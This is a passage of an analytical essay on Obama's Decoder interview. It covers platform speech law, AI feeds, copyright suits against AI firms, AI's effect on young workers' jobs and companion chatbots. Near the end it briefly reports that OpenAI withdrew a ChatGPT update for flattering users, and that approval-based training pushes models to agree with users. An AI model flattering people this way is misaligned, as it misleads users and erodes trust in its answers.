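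Obama also said at Stanford that he lacked confidence in "any single individual or organization, private or public" to decide who gets to hear what. That statement and his remark to Patel about free speech on platforms, which Turley leaves out, rebut the charge that Obama objects only to government censorship. The injunction is also weak support for Turley's argument, because the Supreme Court had already paused it by the time he wrote. In June 2024 the Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

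But Turley is right that Obama falls well short of being a free speech absolutist. In the same speech, Obama said that content moderation "doesn't go far enough", and he wanted a regulatory structure that would help in "slowing the spread of harmful content". If regulators decide which lawful content is harmful, they are doing more than inspecting. Obama did not say who would decide. His position is fairly ordinary: speech should usually be free, and the public may sometimes weigh its harms. It is also well short of the "massive censorship" Turley accuses him of supporting.

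### Are platforms common carriers?

Obama denied that social media platforms are common carriers, which are businesses, such as phone companies, that must serve all customers alike and do not choose what those customers say. Platforms moderate content by deciding what to remove, label, rank or promote, and they sell advertising based on those decisions. Once a company makes such choices, he argued, the public need not "leave that entirely to a private company". He said people should at least know how it decides and what its algorithms amplify, even if nothing it does is illegal.

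Obama complained that the large platforms want to be common carriers, and Patel called this "the Clarence Thomas view". But Thomas, a conservative Supreme Court justice, was making a different point. He suggested in a 2021 opinion that lawmakers might treat dominant platforms as common carriers and so limit their right to exclude users. The companies have fought this idea in court. They want a phone company's protection from liability for what customers say, which Section 230 largely gives them, without the duty to serve everybody that Thomas's proposal would impose. Obama's complaint about that combination is fair.

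Patel then told Obama that treating platforms as carriers takes away their power to choose what they carry, but that if they exercise editorial control, the First Amendment protects their choices and "regulations get very, very difficult".

The Supreme Court largely agreed with Patel eight months later. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that drew on the common-carrier idea, as Patel notes in his introduction on AIPressRoom. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida restricted bans on political candidates. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform that compiles a feed under its own content standards makes protected editorial choices, much as a newspaper does, and that a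 state may not override them to produce what it considers a better balance of views. By that reasoning, Obama described the platforms accurately, but his description weakens the case for regulating them.

Kagan left open whether the First Amendment protects an algorithm that responds only to how users behave, without applying any standards about content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, doubted that such an algorithm expresses anything. This matters for Obama's argument because much of the amplification he worries about comes from ranking posts by what keeps people looking. A company that only ranks posts this way may have weaker protection than one that promotes its own values. Real feeds do both, so courts will struggle to separate them.

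Even the modest disclosure Obama requested can conflict with the First Amendment. California required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. A year later, Mendez relied on that decision for the rule that a transparency law faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. In 2022, two other appeals courts had been more receptive to general disclosure duties in the Texas and Florida laws, but the Supreme Court set aside both judgments in *Moody* without settling the matter.

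A law that requires companies to disclose facts about a product may do better in court. xAI challenged California's requirement that AI companies disclose what is in their training data, but a federal court refused to block it. California is now defending that decision on appeal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

Obama's meat inspector analogy suggests another approach, in which regulators and approved researchers see how a platform works but the company does not have to publish its opinions. At Stanford, Obama praised a bipartisan Senate bill along these lines, which Congress has not passed, and the European Union's Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data.

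### Red Lion and the missing hook

Obama said the country had written rules for new media before, when radio and television arrived. He said it was easier then because there were only a few companies and the public "technically owned the airwaves". Patel then brought up *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*, a 1969 Supreme Court case.

The case concerned the Fairness Doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission adopted in 1949. Broadcasters had to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views, and people whom a station attacked could demand time to reply. A Pennsylvania radio station refused to give a journalist free time to reply after a preacher attacked him on air. The Court sided with the commission. It reasoned that because more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, the government had to choose who got a licence and could require licence holders to share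 airtime with people who had been denied one.

Patel asked whether the same reasoning could work for the internet. Obama said "you have to find a different kind of hook" and tried to offer one. He said public ownership of the airwaves was "just another way of saying, this affects everybody", so everybody should have a say.

The Supreme Court has not treated it that way. Newspapers affect everybody too, but in 1974 the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had attacked them, although it acknowledged the argument that a few owners had come to dominate the press. The usual explanation for the difference from *Red Lion* is that newspapers do not need a scarce public frequency. In 1997 the Court declined to apply the broadcasting cases to the internet for much the same reason. Obama himself describes the internet as abundant, saying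 "there is so much content" and that anybody can post any idea.

He also remembered the old rules as less controversial than they were. He told Patel there was "no sense that somehow that was anti-democratic", though he added that he was not arguing for or against them. Broadcasters had challenged the Fairness Doctrine in the Supreme Court, and the commission abolished it in 1987 after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. In 2011, during Obama's presidency, the commission deleted what was left of it from the rulebook.

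Rules about content can be hard to make effective even when they have a legal basis. When Patel asked whether the government could make TikTok show children more science, Obama recalled the old requirements for children's television, which he said had kept getting weaker until "anything qualified as children's television".

Regulation could rest on other legal grounds. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that cable companies must carry local television stations, because cable operators controlled the wire into the home and the rule did not depend on what the stations said. Congress might use similar reasoning to require a dominant platform to let users move their contacts and posts to a rival. That would limit the platform's market power without telling it what to show, so it would give the public much less say over content than Obama had in mind. His principle is a good reason for citizens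 to care how platforms work, but a judge could not use it to distinguish a platform from a newspaper.

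## AI-made feeds, creative work and jobs

In the last third of the interview, Obama discussed problems that he mostly did not expect regulators to solve. He looked to consumers to improve social media feeds, to the courts to get artists paid, and to public debate to work out what to do about jobs.

### Feeds that tell people what they already think

Patel said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had just told investors that AI would make or edit more of what people see on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. He asked whether the government should stop this. Obama answered that business models that "just feed people exactly what they already believe" to sell them things are bad for democracy. He was happy for AI to help him buy jeans, but for politics and culture he wanted places that make people curious about how others see the world. He was "skeptical that you can come up with perfect regulations",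 so he thought consumers and companies would have to find alternatives themselves.

All laws are imperfect, so imperfection is a weak reason to give up on the regulation Obama had called for at Stanford. He cited his two daughters, then in their twenties, as evidence that the market would respond. They had found almost every social media app "kind of boring after a while".

One AI-made feed did lose its appeal quickly. OpenAI released Sora, an app for sharing short AI-generated videos, in September 2025, and it soon topped the US App Store charts. But new downloads fell 32 percent between November and December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). By February they had dropped from 3.3 million a month to 1.1 million, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App Following Six Months of Controversy*. In March OpenAI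 announced it would close the app.

Boredom probably contributed, but OpenAI had other reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. Downloads count new users and do not show how long existing ones stayed.

Zuckerberg's plan was always to mix AI-made material into feeds people already use, and that is going better. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* in July 2026, he promised a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" alongside posts from friends and creators. Time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, and Meta largely credited better recommendations. The growth suggests that users as a whole are less bored than Obama's daughters were, but it does not show whether they learned anything.

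AI video has also spread on TikTok. Kapwing, a video-software company, opened a new TikTok account and classed about 59 percent of the videos it was shown as low-quality AI content, or "slop", in *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. The sample was the first 500 videos, according to Net Influencer. Kapwing used only one account, and its staff decided what counted as slop. TikTok also knows little about a new user's tastes, so the count reflects what the platform shows by default more than what people choose.

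Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give better evidence on how feeds affect political opinions. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. The switch had no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

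Switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the change in users' opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to. Obama worried about feeds that repeat what people already believe, but X's feed changed some of what its users believed. If X's results are typical, users who get bored and leave may keep the opinions they picked up.

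Relying on boredom is also a problem because people who enjoy a one-sided feed have no reason to leave it. The damage to democracy that Obama fears falls mostly on other people, and markets are usually bad at correcting that sort of harm.

Some of the alternatives he hoped for exist. The social network Bluesky lets anyone build a feed for others to use. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 people who had built such feeds, on subjects from anime and gaming to science and news. Meta now lets Instagram users describe in ordinary language what they want to see. Both give people more control, but people can use it to see even less of what others think.

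*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that AI answers in news search made readers' collective attention more diverse and that readers who got them spent 6.4 percent more time on articles. But these readers had gone looking for news, so they were already curious.

### Artists and copyright

Obama thought the same appetite for surprise would protect artists. "For elevator music, AI is going to work fine," he said, but he considered Bob Dylan and Stevie Wonder different because human genius is "almost a mutation", messy and unpredictable.

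The joke raises a serious objection, because very few musicians are comparable to Bob Dylan and many pay their rent with advertising jingles, background tracks and session work. If AI takes that work, fewer people will be able to afford the years of practice that original work requires. Obama's argument supports the view that audiences will still want great artists, but it barely covers how most artists will make a living.

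Patel then said that copyright lawsuits could stop AI "in its tracks". Authors, musicians and artists were suing AI companies for training models on their work without permission. The companies' main defence is fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Patel asked Obama, as an author, whether such training was appropriate.

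Obama did not answer that. He said that he and Michelle Obama had already sold a lot of books and were doing fine, and predicted that people with legitimate claims would "figure out ways to get paid" through the courts and regulators. He added that Biden's order "speaks to" the issue, though its only copyright provision was a request for recommendations from the patent office.

Transcripts differ on how much Obama thought the copyright lawsuits would slow AI down. *Pres. Obama talks AI copyright lawsuits with Nilay Patel on Decoder*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, has "I don't think that'll just be a speed bump", which would mean he expected a lasting obstacle. The transcript of The Verge's recording puts a comma after "I don't think", which suggests he dropped that sentence and started another, saying the lawsuits would be only a speed bump. The second version is more likely, because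 he had just said that the suits might impede large language models "for a while", and he went straight on to jobs as "the broader question".

On that reading, his forecast has held up well for the largest AI companies. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled, two days apart, that training models on books was fair use in the cases before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". But he also held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated books to keep in a central library.

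In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors' lawyers had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. He thought training a model on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because the model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Patel had made nearly the same point when he told Obama that a cannon of "C plus content" would upend any business model on the internet. Alsup was unimpressed by the argument and compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing books.

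Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement won final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Authors got paid, as Obama had predicted. The cost hardly slowed Anthropic, which announced $13 billion in new investment the week it disclosed the settlement. But the money was for pirated copies, not for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer who buys one copy of each book and scans it owes the author nothing more.

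A copyright suit that only slows down a company with billions of dollars can put a start-up out of business. ROSS Intelligence used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool. It closed in early 2021 and blamed the cost of the resulting lawsuit. On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled that the training was not fair use. The judges distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling leaves open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

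The biggest test is a combined set of suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. It includes the case that George R.R. Martin and other authors filed against OpenAI six weeks before the interview. The suits were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). If the courts adopt Chhabria's reasoning, developers may have to license much of what they train on, which would turn Obama's speed bump into a permanent cost.

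Owners of famous work have been able to influence how AI companies use it without waiting for the courts. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that Disney made a deal in 2025 to put its characters in Sora, and that OpenAI restricted videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson after protests from family estates and an actors' union. An unknown illustrator has much less bargaining power and will probably depend on class actions like the one against Anthropic.

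### "What are you telling young people coming up?"

Obama considered jobs a bigger problem than copyright. He asked what happens when a large language model or another kind of AI can do 10 percent of existing jobs better than people. He gave no source or date for the 10 percent, so it is best read as a hypothetical. Even if it came true, it would not mean 10 percent unemployment, because customers may want more of a task when it becomes cheaper, and workers may move to tasks that AI does badly.

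He was more definite that retraining everyone as coders no longer works. He said there was "a little bit of naivete" during his presidency among people who thought everyone should do this. He was one of the most prominent of them. In 2013 he recorded a video urging young Americans to learn to program, and in 2016 he asked Congress for $4 billion to help states teach computer science in schools.

Later developments have supported his doubts about that advice. Zuckerberg told investors in July that coding was the first field in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had "really taken off". AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, though about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition,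 grades AI-written changes on whether the person in charge of a project would accept them. Anthropic reported in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in its comparison. Companies still need people who can judge AI's work, even though it now writes much of the code and does a growing share of the thinking.

Law was Obama's other example. He said AI could probably match a second-year associate, a junior lawyer at a firm, on a research memo. Four minutes later he asked what happens if it beats a third- or fourth-year associate. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave legal research questions to four AI tools and a group of lawyers. The tools scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. But answering research questions is only part of an associate's job, and courts have repeatedly punished lawyers for filing briefs that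 cite cases a chatbot made up.

If AI is replacing workers, beginners are most likely to be affected early, because a company can stop hiring juniors without firing anyone. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their first paper on the subject, which used payroll records covering millions of workers, had put the relative decline at 13 percent a year earlier.
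- In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not noticeably fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026).
- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

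None of these studies could assign AI to employers at random, so they estimate its effect by comparing occupations. The Canadian result shows that hiring of young people can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, a decline that a study of exposed jobs alone would wrongly attribute to it. The American and French results are harder to attribute to other causes because the gap follows exposure. Together they suggest that AI is making it harder for some young people to start a career, but they do not show mass job losses. Obama's question about what to tell young people therefore looks more urgent than his question about 10 percent of jobs. Law firms that use AI instead of junior lawyers will also need another source of future partners.

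Obama listed subjects for "conversations" but offered no plan. The subjects were better pay for work AI cannot do, such as nursing, teaching, childcare and art; the length of the working week and ways to share jobs; and where independent contractors would get healthcare and pensions.

Pay for care and teaching is the hardest of these to leave to the market. If office workers lose their jobs to AI, many will look for work in schools, nurseries and hospitals, and more applicants tend to hold wages down. Taxpayers or parents pay for most of this work, so raising wages would require higher taxes or fees, or some of the wealth AI creates. Workers will likewise welcome a shorter week only if somebody makes up the lost pay.

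Health cover is the most familiar problem, because most working-age Americans with private insurance get it through an employer and can lose it with their job. Obama's Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up marketplaces where contractors can buy insurance, but he did not mention it or suggest how to extend it. In September 2026 he was still asking Democrats for a plan on jobs.

### "A tool, not a buddy"

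Near the end, Patel asked whether Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had flirted with Obama yet. Its chatbot had become notorious in February 2023 for telling a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Obama said Bing had not flirted with him. But he had raised with designers that they build some chatbots to feel human, partly because this makes them work better and partly because it "just makes it cooler". He thought of AI as "a tool, not a buddy", and wanted government to help teach the public what the models can and cannot do.

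He then compared a chatbot to a mirror, and told people not to mistake the reflection for "some other consciousness". The comparison was already in use, and Decoder's show notes link to an essay called *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing*. Obama gave no argument for the comparison, which combines two claims.

Current chatbots can find a bug in a program its owner does not understand, so they do more than give people back what they put in. The idea that they reflect their users is still partly right, because developers train models partly on users' approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

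Obama also claimed that there is no conscious being behind the screen. That may well be true, but it does not follow from the first claim, since a person who flatters everyone is still conscious. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what consciousness requires, and Obama did not say why he was sure.

His practical worry applies whether or not chatbots feel anything, because people can become attached to them either way. Lawmakers have begun to respond to such attachments, partly because parents sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion chatbots, which are built to act as friends or partners, to remind users regularly that they are not human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human. If the company knows a user is a child, the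 chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

These laws put the public education Obama talked about inside the product, where the people who need it will see it. But a reminder mainly helps people who are confused about what they are talking to. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist largely by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.
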